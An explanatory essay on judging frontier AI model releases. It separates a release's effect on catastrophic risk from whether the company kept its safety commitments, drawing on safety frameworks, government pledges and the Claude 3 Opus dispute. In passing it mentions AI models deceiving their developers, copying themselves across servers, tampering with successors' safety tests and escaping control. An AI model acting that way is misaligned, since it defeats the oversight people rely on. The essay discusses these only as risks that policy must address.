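# Judging Frontier AI Releases: Effect on Catastrophic Risk and Adherence to Earlier Commitments

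## Two questions to ask about a model release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. A few companies build such models and decide when to release them. Some of these models could help a user make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and some might act in ways their makers never intended. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and regulators therefore examine each release closely.

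People judging a model release tend to ask whether it made a catastrophe more likely and whether the company did what it had said it would do. The first question is about the release's *risk impact*, which is the change it causes in the probability or size of a catastrophe, compared with what would have happened without it. The second is about the company's *adherence*, which is whether its conduct matched the commitments in force when it acted. A *commitment* is a statement by which a company leads others to rely on its future conduct. All four combinations of answers can occur, and the table gives an invented example of each.

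| | Commitment kept (invented examples) | Commitment broken (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| **Release raised catastrophic risk** | A company runs every test its policy requires. The model turns out to be very good at sabotaging water systems, a danger the policy omits. | A company promised to hold back any model that helps novices make a pathogen until its filters work. It releases one while the filters still fail. |
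| **Release did not raise catastrophic risk** | A company completes its tests and publishes them on release day. The model can do nothing dangerous that free models cannot already do. | A company promised a safety report on release day and publishes it four weeks late. The model is weaker than a dozen others on the market. |

The bottom row also includes releases that lower the risk, such as a model that helps defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them.

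Definitions of catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. The most exact comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law on large AI developers (*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

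In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would meet California's threshold but probably fall well short of Anthropic's. California's threshold is more practical because an outsider can check whether an event met it.

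### What counts as a release

Companies seldom release a model in one step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, when staff train and test a model in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work, and then external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

Internal deployment can be dangerous even though no outsider uses the model. A model that does much of a company's research has the opportunity to tamper with its successors or their safety tests, and thieves can steal a model that hasn't been announced. Anthropic has therefore promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those the company has already analyzed publicly.

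The next stage is usually limited access for a few chosen customers or testers, and the rules are often looser here. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment.

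General availability means that anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the model stays on the company's own computers. The company can therefore watch for misuse, tighten the filters, or withdraw the model. It loses those options if it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then copy the open-weight model, alter it, and remove its protections, and no one can recall it.

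The release stage matters to both questions. The same model may pose little risk when fifty people are testing it and substantial risk as a free download. A commitment usually takes effect at a particular stage, so a company and its critics can disagree about which stage a model has reached. For example, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a brief by the campaign group PauseAI, Google called a release "experimental" to explain why a model that anyone could already use had no safety report.

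### How a safety framework works

Most commitments about catastrophic risk are now in safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish on the subject. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. They differ a good deal in substance, but most follow roughly the same steps, which are easiest to see for a single danger, such as a biological weapon.

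The company begins with a threat model, an account of how its model could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology might want to make a known pathogen, lack the practical skill, and get the missing help from a chatbot. METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others, including models that copy themselves from server to server and models that deceive their developers. A danger left out of the framework will usually have no threshold and no required safeguard.

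Then the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the story becomes realistic enough to call for protection. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These baselines stay fixed as the technology improves. A model can therefore cross a threshold a year after its rivals did, and the company is still committed to the safeguards even if the release changes the danger to the world very little.

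The company tests a model to find out where it stands. Google runs early warning evaluations and sets alert thresholds that should trip before a model reaches the critical level. For biology, testers may ask the model exam-style questions or run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. These tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, so a hurried test can make a model look safer than it is. METR found a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

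A model that reaches the threshold must have certain safeguards. Security measures protect the weights from theft. Deployment measures limit what users can obtain, and Anthropic's include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, along with bounties for people who report ways around the classifiers. Google's staff then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, and for the most dangerous capabilities they support the estimate with a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power remains an aspiration.

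Who then decides whether to release the model depends on the developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for release relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, said in court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

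METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Deciding whether those conditions apply takes judgment, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google's staff may also consider how capable other public models are and how poorly they are protected. This comparison concerns a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, as distinct from its absolute risk, the total risk it poses.

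Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Judging adherence therefore requires finding the version in force on the day the company acted.

### Where the commitments come from

While companies were developing their own frameworks, they also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary pledges at the White House, summarized in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial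 Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. Several have little to do with catastrophic risk, since they concern watermarks for AI-made images, research on bias, and the use of AI against problems like cancer. Others matter a great deal here. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber dangers. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they had run.

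That scope is narrow. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. None of the eight requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing, so a company could find something alarming while red-teaming a model, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking the letter of these commitments.

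The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further on this point. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

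This promise is strong, but it leaves the companies a good deal of discretion. They define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" as appropriate, and they judge whether a model has breached one. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. By METR's count, four more companies signed later. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on METR's list of companies with published frameworks as of December 2025.

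Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before Seoul, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute. A framework usually gives critics more to check than a joint pledge does, because the company uses it to set out its thresholds, its tests and who decides. It may also be legally binding, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

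Some commitments have no agreed public text. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies give other assurances to their employees or investors, and some emerge gradually from what executives say. It seems right to count these, because people act on what they believe a company has promised. The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on Anthropic's earlier policy when making important decisions. But the vaguer an assurance is, the easier it is for a company to deny giving it and for a critic to remember it as firmer than it was.

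### What would answer each question

To judge how a release changed catastrophic risk, an analyst has to compare the world after the release with one in which the company held the model back. The second world can't be observed, so the analyst has to estimate what people could already do with other models, who would have misused this one, how well its safeguards would have stopped them, and how soon a competitor would have released something similar. A year without a disaster proves little, because a release can raise the probability of a disaster that doesn't happen.

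Judging adherence requires a different comparison, between what a company committed to and what it did. The evidence is the text in force at the time, the relevant dates, and the record of what the company tested, published and released. Much of this is public, and an outsider can sometimes settle the question by checking dates. In other cases, the answer depends on how to interpret a phrase like "as appropriate", or on facts the company hasn't made public.

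The two questions can have different answers, as a small real case shows. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported a few instances where it had not met the full letter of the requirements. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. The delay can be established from dates, but the judgment of minimal risk is Anthropic's own, and the weak tests make it somewhat harder to trust because they were part of the evidence for it.

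Anthropic's current policy assigns the two questions to separate reviews. External reviewers, when the company engages them, comment on its risk assessments and the overall level of risk. The policy also calls for another third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. This check focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its models had become much more dangerous that year.

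Everyday language blurs the two questions, mainly through the words "safe" and "responsible". The White House text pairs an obligation to behave responsibly with an obligation to ensure that products are safe. At Seoul the companies agreed to develop and deploy their models "responsibly, in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", which makes responsibility a matter of keeping those commitments. The same document has a heading about accountability for "safely developing and deploying" models, and the undertaking beneath it is to adhere to the commitments above, so "safely" there comes close to meaning "as promised". Company statements also pair the words freely. When a company calls a release responsible, one critic may reply that the model is dangerous and another that the company broke its word. Evidence that fully answers one critic may not address the other's complaint.

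## Why a kept promise might matter apart from its effect on risk

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3, a family of three models, the largest of which was Opus. Anthropic said that the family set new industry benchmarks and that Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests. Much of the criticism that followed was about an apparently broken promise and had little to do with how Opus might be misused. A number of people who cared about AI safety had understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier forward, but it was now advertising that it had done so.

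### The dispute over Claude 3 Opus

The supposed promise fitted Anthropic's reason for existing. Its founders held that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models, so a safety-minded company has to build them. But releasing the best model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and they may skimp on safety as a result. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in an early account of its strategy. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for research, and begun offering it to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A listener could easily conclude that Anthropic's rule was to build models at the frontier but release only models behind it.

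Most of the evidence that Anthropic promised to follow such a rule is private. The main witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to commenters on the post *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Moskovitz said that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to him that Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier". The writer Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only second-best ones. Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi quotes, remembers Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company "commits to not push the frontier".

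Amodei's public statements were softer. In interviews he said that companies shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than their competitors, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. Those remarks suggest that Anthropic intends to stay slightly behind, but they don't rule out launching a model slightly ahead of its competitors'.

Other people close to the company remembered no promise at all. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard one of them say this. What he had heard was a general intention to think carefully about releases. Nobody in the argument produced a quotation from the senior staff said to have given these private assurances. And a leaked pitch deck told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would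 be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which is an odd thing to write if you plan to stay in second place. (Branwen saw no contradiction, since a company can be far ahead in the laboratory and still hold its best model back.)

Even people who accepted that Amodei had said something of the kind could deny that Anthropic had broken its word, because "meaningfully" is vague. Anthropic's announcement compared Opus with older published results for GPT-4, as the company acknowledged in a footnote. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. On that evidence, Opus roughly matched a competitor's existing product. Hubinger also pointed out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predated the launch, tied the pace of development to safety measures and didn't mention any rule about staying behind. The policy may have replaced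 any earlier understanding.

Critics found this last reply unsatisfying, because the policy's text would fit a company that intended to stay behind equally well. They also disagreed about what should count as evidence of a breach. Some thought it fair to discount the launch announcement, since marketing departments exaggerate. Others answered that almost no commitment is enforceable if a company's own public claims can't be used against it. One critic argued that the announcement was misleading if Opus didn't outperform its peers, and that the earlier assurances were misleading if it did.

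Meanwhile, there was a separate debate about the release's consequences. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, noted that people concerned about safety had been debating whether the release was bad, and said he lacked a good picture of all the considerations. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on the basis of its consequences. It argued that if OpenAI alone sold the clearly best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge what it liked and would attract heavy investment. But investors choosing among several companies with comparable products couldn't tell which would win and would expect thinner profits, so they would split their money. A strong Claude might therefore slow the leader down. The post granted that more competitors could make an agreement to stop harder to reach, but said no such agreement was in prospect anyway.

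This mechanism is reasonable, but the post gave no data for it, and the effect could easily be the opposite. A credible second competitor might persuade investors that the whole field is worth entering. If the argument is right, the release had a good effect on risk. But the leading reply in the comments was that this didn't address the charge that Anthropic had led people, including an investor, to believe something false about its plans.

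One commenter then confused the two questions by citing a reader poll as showing that most people on the forum thought the release reasonable. Another objected that the poll showed only that most respondents didn't think the release had increased risk. The second commenter thought the release had been unreasonable because of the earlier assurances, and dreaded seeing the poll read as approval. The first commenter corrected the post.

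The evidence seems good enough to conclude that people at Anthropic, probably including Amodei, gave several listeners a firm expectation about how the company would release models. It doesn't establish exactly what they said, or whether releasing Opus went against it. Later models have made the question about Opus less important. In April 2026, Zvi described Anthropic's newest models as very clearly the frontier, so if there was a promise and it was meant to last, Anthropic has since broken it.

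### What a broken promise can cost

Suppose that Opus added nothing to the danger. Critics have given several reasons for minding anyway, and they vary a good deal in strength.

The simplest reason is that people acted on what they believed. Zvi writes that people made major life decisions on the understanding that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and that nobody corrected them. He says the same of the safety policy. An engineer who joined because of such an understanding can't get the years back. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made a similar complaint after Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026. He argued that the company and its staff had used the firmness of the earlier policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate strictly.

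Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied to him, agreeing that the safety policy had helped recruitment somewhat and adding that he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had helped more. Thomas rejected the point about regulation because he saw the early commitments as an attempt to show lawmakers a model they could write into law. An insider's admission about recruitment is fairly strong evidence that some people relied on what the company said, but how much they relied on it is harder to say. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, has said that he saw many claims of this sort but few specifics about who promised what to whom, and who planned around it. It is fair to ask for those specifics, but private conversations leave few records, and the people best placed to supply the details often still work in the field.

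A second reason is that a company that breaks a small promise may also break a large one, which may concern a model that really is dangerous. Bloom saw a pattern of this kind. Employees reassured him first with the understanding about the frontier and later with the safety policy, and neither held. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the companies, said that as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something expensive for safety in the future had reneged when the time came. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind in order to sell to Google with an ethics board attached, but Google then let him down over the board.

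Whether a small breach predicts a large one depends on what caused it. An evaluation that finishes three days late suggests poor scheduling, which is little reason to expect the company to release a model that teaches people to make bioweapons. Dropping a promise because competitors were gaining is much stronger evidence, since the company will face the same pressure, only stronger, when the stakes are higher. Likewise, a company shows very little by keeping a promise that required no sacrifice.

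There is also evidence that a company can break promises about the future and still behave well under pressure. Zvi credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the US Department of War, whether or not its particular choices were wise. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will do so later. If he is right, promises about the future are a poor guide to a company's character, and observers would do better to watch how it acts when it has to make a decision.

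A third argument concerns agreements between rivals. Companies or governments might one day want to slow down together, and each would have to believe that the others would comply. A simple calculation shows why a reputation could matter. Suppose that a company gains an amount *b* if it and its rival both pause, and loses an amount *c* if it pauses while the rival secretly carries on, compared in each case with having no agreement. If it believes the rival will comply with probability *p*, joining the agreement is worthwhile when

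*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the loss from being cheated is three times the gain from a mutual pause, the company needs to be more than 75% confident that its rival will comply. A broken promise that lowers its confidence from 80% to 70% would therefore be enough to prevent a deal, even if it did no other harm. These numbers are invented, but Zvi makes a similar complaint that Anthropic's retreat from its policy made trust harder, both between the laboratories and between them and governments.

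Karnofsky doubts that the situation is like this, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic's honesty would not make such a company want a mutual pause. Inspections could also partly replace trust. Still, a negotiator would presumably prefer a counterpart with a clean record, and the argument depends only on the willingness of rivals whose participation would matter.

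The last argument is that a promise helps a company resist future temptation. Its leaders may judge calmly today that they shouldn't release a certain kind of model without certain protections. In two years, with a competitor ahead and investors waiting, they may talk themselves into releasing it anyway. A public promise gives them a reason not to, because breaking it would have consequences for them.

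A company that breaks a safety promise faces mostly embarrassment and anger, so the penalty works only if people do get angry. This is why Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, can think that Anthropic's old safety policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but still want people to hold the company to account for breaking it. Zvi agrees, and adds that nobody he knows of wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once said it would. In their view, the penalty is for making a promise the company was never going to keep, and it makes the next company more careful about what it promises.

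There is some evidence that commitments change behavior. Karnofsky, who is skeptical of rigid commitments, credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards on subjects like biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because the policy required robustness. The policy also gave staff a shared goal to cite when they needed help from busy colleagues in other departments. He is unsure that this goal deserved all the effort it received. There is less evidence that commitments can make a company stop altogether. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

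### When the content of the promise seems unimportant

An exchange in July 2025 tested how far people would take the idea that keeping commitments matters for its own sake. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticized Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over its new model, Grok 4. xAI had released the model without a public safety report, as Fortune (2025) also noted. Among other things, Stein-Perlman pointed out that xAI had published a draft safety framework on February 10 and said it would release an updated version within three months, but five months had passed without one.

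One commenter on the forum argued that keeping commitments matters, even commitments to do unimportant things, and that xAI had done pretty badly at this. The same commenter regarded safety frameworks as largely powerless, and many of them as propaganda, and argued that all current models were safe anyway. The commenter thought that what a company asks of regulators was a far better measure of its conduct.

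The concession is interesting because someone who thinks frameworks are nearly worthless can't have expected an updated one to make anybody safer. The commenter didn't say why they cared. Reliance is a weak reason here, since it's hard to imagine that anyone made plans that depended on the second draft of an xAI policy. The predictive argument is stronger. xAI chose the deadline itself and could easily have met it, so missing it suggests that nobody at the company was keeping track of what it had promised. The missed deadline is much weaker evidence of what xAI would do if keeping its word meant giving up a year's lead.

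Stein-Perlman cared about the missing work for a related reason. He wasn't worried about catastrophe from current models either, but he thought a company's present reporting indicates whether it will notice warning signs later and be honest about them when honesty makes it look bad. The commenter agreed that this was the thing to measure but doubted that frameworks measure it, since a company can write a polished one to reassure people. So the two disagreed mainly about which evidence is good, which could in principle be settled by comparing companies' early paperwork with their later conduct.

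### The case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky has made the fullest argument on the other side. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and then pushed for a year to loosen the company's policy. He has an obvious interest in defending the result, but he also has unusually extensive experience of how commitments affect a company from the inside.

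Karnofsky's central claim is that people writing commitments about AI don't know enough to write good ones. The technology changes quickly, and a rule that looked prudent at first can later require something useless or harmful. His best example concerns the theft of model weights. People generally understood Anthropic's earlier policy to imply that, once its models reached certain abilities, it would need to protect their weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those abilities within about two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such strong protection that fast without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly help less careful companies.

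If he is right about the competitors, a company that kept its promise in this case would make the world more dangerous. Those who value adherence have to say whether they would still want the company to keep it, and as Habryka and Zvi show, many wouldn't.

Karnofsky's other objections are about how people behave under a rule they think is unreasonable. They may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Safety-minded employees, who tend to do the work these policies create, may spend their time on compliance when other work would reduce more risk. He suspects that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights partly displaced duller security improvements that would have guarded against many kinds of attack. Other employees who see a safety rule create large burdens for little benefit may turn against safety rules in general.

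Rigid commitments can also bias the evidence about danger. If a company must stop once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason not to declare it. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's justifications for its revision and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This seems to me the most troubling of his points, because outsiders depend on those same findings to judge how a release affects risk. A company might keep a strict promise on paper only because the promise had biased its assessment.

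He concludes that people should judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is wrong. He argues that it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason and easier to change a bad policy. He would rather have companies set goals that are both ambitious and achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than the world record.

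Much of this is persuasive as advice about which promises to make. It is less persuasive about promises a company has already made, because other people have acted on them, and what those people would lose if the company broke its word should count when judging the decision. Also, if a company will keep a commitment only as long as it thinks the commitment wise, others learn little from the commitment beyond the company's current plans. That information is useful, but it isn't what an employee or a rival government wanted from a promise. Habryka objected on these grounds to Anthropic staff continuing to use the word "committed", and Zvi proposed "intending" as the accurate replacement.

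Karnofsky replies that revising the policy took much time and effort, so Anthropic cannot change it on a whim. He also notes that METR's original proposal included an escape clause, which let a developer continue if others' recklessness left it no good alternative, provided it said openly that its development was no longer safe. Such a clause addresses much of his own complaint about rigidity. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do can say so at the start, so that nobody relies on a stronger commitment than it is making.

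### What makes an assurance binding, and what ends it

Several of these disputes depend on whether a company can owe people something when it never used the word "promise". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued influentially in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong because of what one person deliberately led another to expect, whether or not they used a special formula or social ritual.

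His main principle is roughly this. Suppose Ben wants to be assured that Ana will do something. Ana knows this and intentionally leads him to expect that she will do it, in order to give him that assurance. She has good reason to think she has succeeded, and both of them understand what is going on. Then Ana must do it, unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification. Winks, hints and a reassuring tone can satisfy these conditions as well as a signed letter can.

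Scanlon also describes weaker duties for cases that fall short of this. People must take care not to lead someone to form a reasonable but false expectation if that person would lose significantly by relying on it. Anyone who has created such an expectation, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. She can do what the other person expected, give a timely warning, or make up for the damage.

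These distinctions help in judging the Claude 3 release. If Amodei knew that Moskovitz wanted assurance about the frontier and tried to provide it, then the full duty applied, whatever phrase he used. If he was only thinking aloud about strategy and his listeners heard a commitment, he had no duty to stay behind the frontier. But once Anthropic knew how widespread the belief was, it had a duty to correct it. This weaker charge is easier to support because it doesn't require reconstructing a private conversation from 2022, though it does require showing that the company knew. Zvi believes that it should have known, and one critic suspected that it found the misunderstanding useful.

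One commenter thought that people who believed the promise had only themselves to blame, because no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could keep it for long. This objection matters under Scanlon's weaker principles, which protect only reasonable expectations. But Anthropic made its early assurances before ChatGPT set off a commercial race, when the idea that a company could keep such a promise was less far-fetched. It would also be strange if a company could escape a deliberate assurance by arguing that nobody should have believed it.

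A weakness of this theory is that if obligations rest on expectations, a company owes nothing to people who never believed its promise. Yudkowsky says he never trusted Anthropic's policy at all, so on this theory Anthropic didn't wrong him by changing it. A company with a bad enough reputation could then make any promise without being obliged to keep it. Some philosophers avoid this problem by holding that a promise gives the other person the right to decide what the promiser does, regardless of what that person expects. The difference matters little in the practical disputes, because public promises nearly always reach some people who believe them.

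Scanlon's account is also fairly clear about when Ana no longer has to keep her promise. Ben can release her from it, and an emergency might justify her in breaking it, as when keeping it would badly hurt someone else. She isn't released just because she comes to think another course would be somewhat better, since Ben wanted protection against her changing her mind. Karnofsky's argument about weight security might count as a special justification if pausing would do as much harm as he believes, but his general proposal to judge revisions on the merits, with no presumption against them, would not.

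Consent is harder to obtain when a company has made its assurance to the public. Moskovitz could have released Amodei with a phone call, but nobody can release Anthropic on behalf of everyone who read its policy. In the company's defense, the policy's text always allowed for revision, so a careful reader could have expected only that Anthropic would follow it until announcing a change. But Anthropic's employees sometimes described a firmer commitment than the text contained. Habryka reports that they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, and Thomas has conceded that much of the early presentation was more ironclad than it should have been.

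When nobody can give consent, early notice is the nearest substitute, because it lets people change their plans before they lose anything more. Zvi thanks Anthropic for announcing in 2026 that it would no longer keep its old commitments, rather than waiting until it had to break one. Anthropic made no comparable announcement with Claude 3. Three months after that launch, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, critics were still asking whether the company considered itself bound.

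## How to estimate whether a release raised catastrophic risk

Even a full transcript of what Amodei told his investors wouldn't reveal whether Claude 3 Opus made a catastrophe more likely. That depends on the difference between two probabilities:

risk impact = P(catastrophe if the company releases the model) − P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

P stands for probability, and both terms cover the same period, such as the next year. The release raised the risk if the result is positive and lowered it if the result is negative. Catastrophes differ in size, so an analyst may multiply each probability by the expected harm. For example, an added 5 in 100,000 chance of an event that would kill a million people equals 50 more expected deaths.

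Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate these probabilities from past records. It is more practical to estimate the probability of each route by which a release could lead to disaster. When these probabilities are small, they can be added up.

The most obvious way a release could raise catastrophic risk is through misuse by customers. The added risk depends on how many people would try to cause mass harm, how often the safeguards would fail to stop them, and how much the model's help would improve their chance of success. The weights could also be stolen, but they exist from the day training ends, so a release adds to this risk only by publicizing the model and perhaps putting the weights on a few more servers.

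A misaligned model might also do harm that no person intended, on a customer's computers or its developer's. A strong release can make rivals hurry. Testing the model cannot measure this effect, and the debate over Opus showed that people disagree even about its direction.

### One release and three baselines

Suppose a company has released a model with strong skills in biology and hacking, and a rival already sells a similar one. The table gives the chance per 100,000 of a catastrophe in the next year by each route. The numbers are invented.

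| Route (invented numbers) | The actual world, with the release | No such model exists | Nothing better than the company's previous model exists | The rival's similar model is on sale and the company withholds its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | 50 | 10 | 33 | 48 |
| Theft of a model | 20 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| Misaligned action | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Rivals hurrying | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
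| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **70** | **95** |
| **Increase in the actual world** | | **90** | **30** | **5** |

(The 10 under "No such model exists" stands for attackers who would manage with textbooks and search engines.)

Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of up to 20 chances in 100,000. The same model with the same safeguards can then pass or fail, depending on the comparison. The increase is 90 compared with a world without such models and 30 compared with a world that stopped at the company's previous model, so the release fails in both cases. If the rival's product would have been on sale anyway, the increase is 5 and the release passes.

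Only the last column gives the release's risk impact, because it describes what would have happened if the company had held its model back. The other baselines measure how the whole industry has changed the level of danger. Two people who agree on every number in the table could still reach opposite verdicts on the release if they use different columns.

The last column is also the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on what a rival would do. If the rival's model had been six months away, holding back the release would have kept risk lower for those six months. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to assume that its competitors are close behind.

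### How small additions make a large total

Comparing a model with a rival's product gives the model's marginal risk. A sensible argument for using this measure is that withholding a model gives up its benefits and protects hardly anyone if customers can buy an equivalent one from a competitor.

The trouble comes when every company reasons this way. Imagine that two companies take turns releasing slightly stronger models, each of which adds 5 chances in 100,000 to the yearly risk. The imaginary regulator would pass every one of them. After 20 releases, the yearly risk has gone up by 100 chances in 100,000, which is five times the increase that the regulator would have accepted in one step. If R₀ is the risk at the start and Rₙ is the risk after *n* releases, then

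(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

Each bracket is one release's marginal risk. A limit on each bracket doesn't limit the total unless someone also limits the number of releases.

If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, since the other was available. But the two releases together caused the whole increase in risk.

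Absolute risk avoids both problems because it includes all the danger a model poses. But a company can't tell from it whether holding back would help, and it can make a careful company look culpable for a situation its rivals created. Marginal risk therefore seems best for judging one company's decision, and absolute risk for deciding whether the industry as a whole has gone too far.

Anthropic's current policy allows for considering both a model's absolute risk and the risk it adds to what competitors have already released. As Zvi reads it, the company's periodic risk reports should be candid about substantial absolute risk even when the added risk is small. Anthropic also measures biological help against a fixed 2023 baseline, which keeps one year's models from being used to justify the next year's, but the baseline is less useful if nobody knows how far above it is too far. In *Fable and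 Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic model, Zvi complained that the scores keep rising modestly and that the company hasn't made clear what score would trigger its next biology threshold. He thought this step was probably safe, but he wasn't convinced the method would catch the dangerous one in advance.

### What assessors measure

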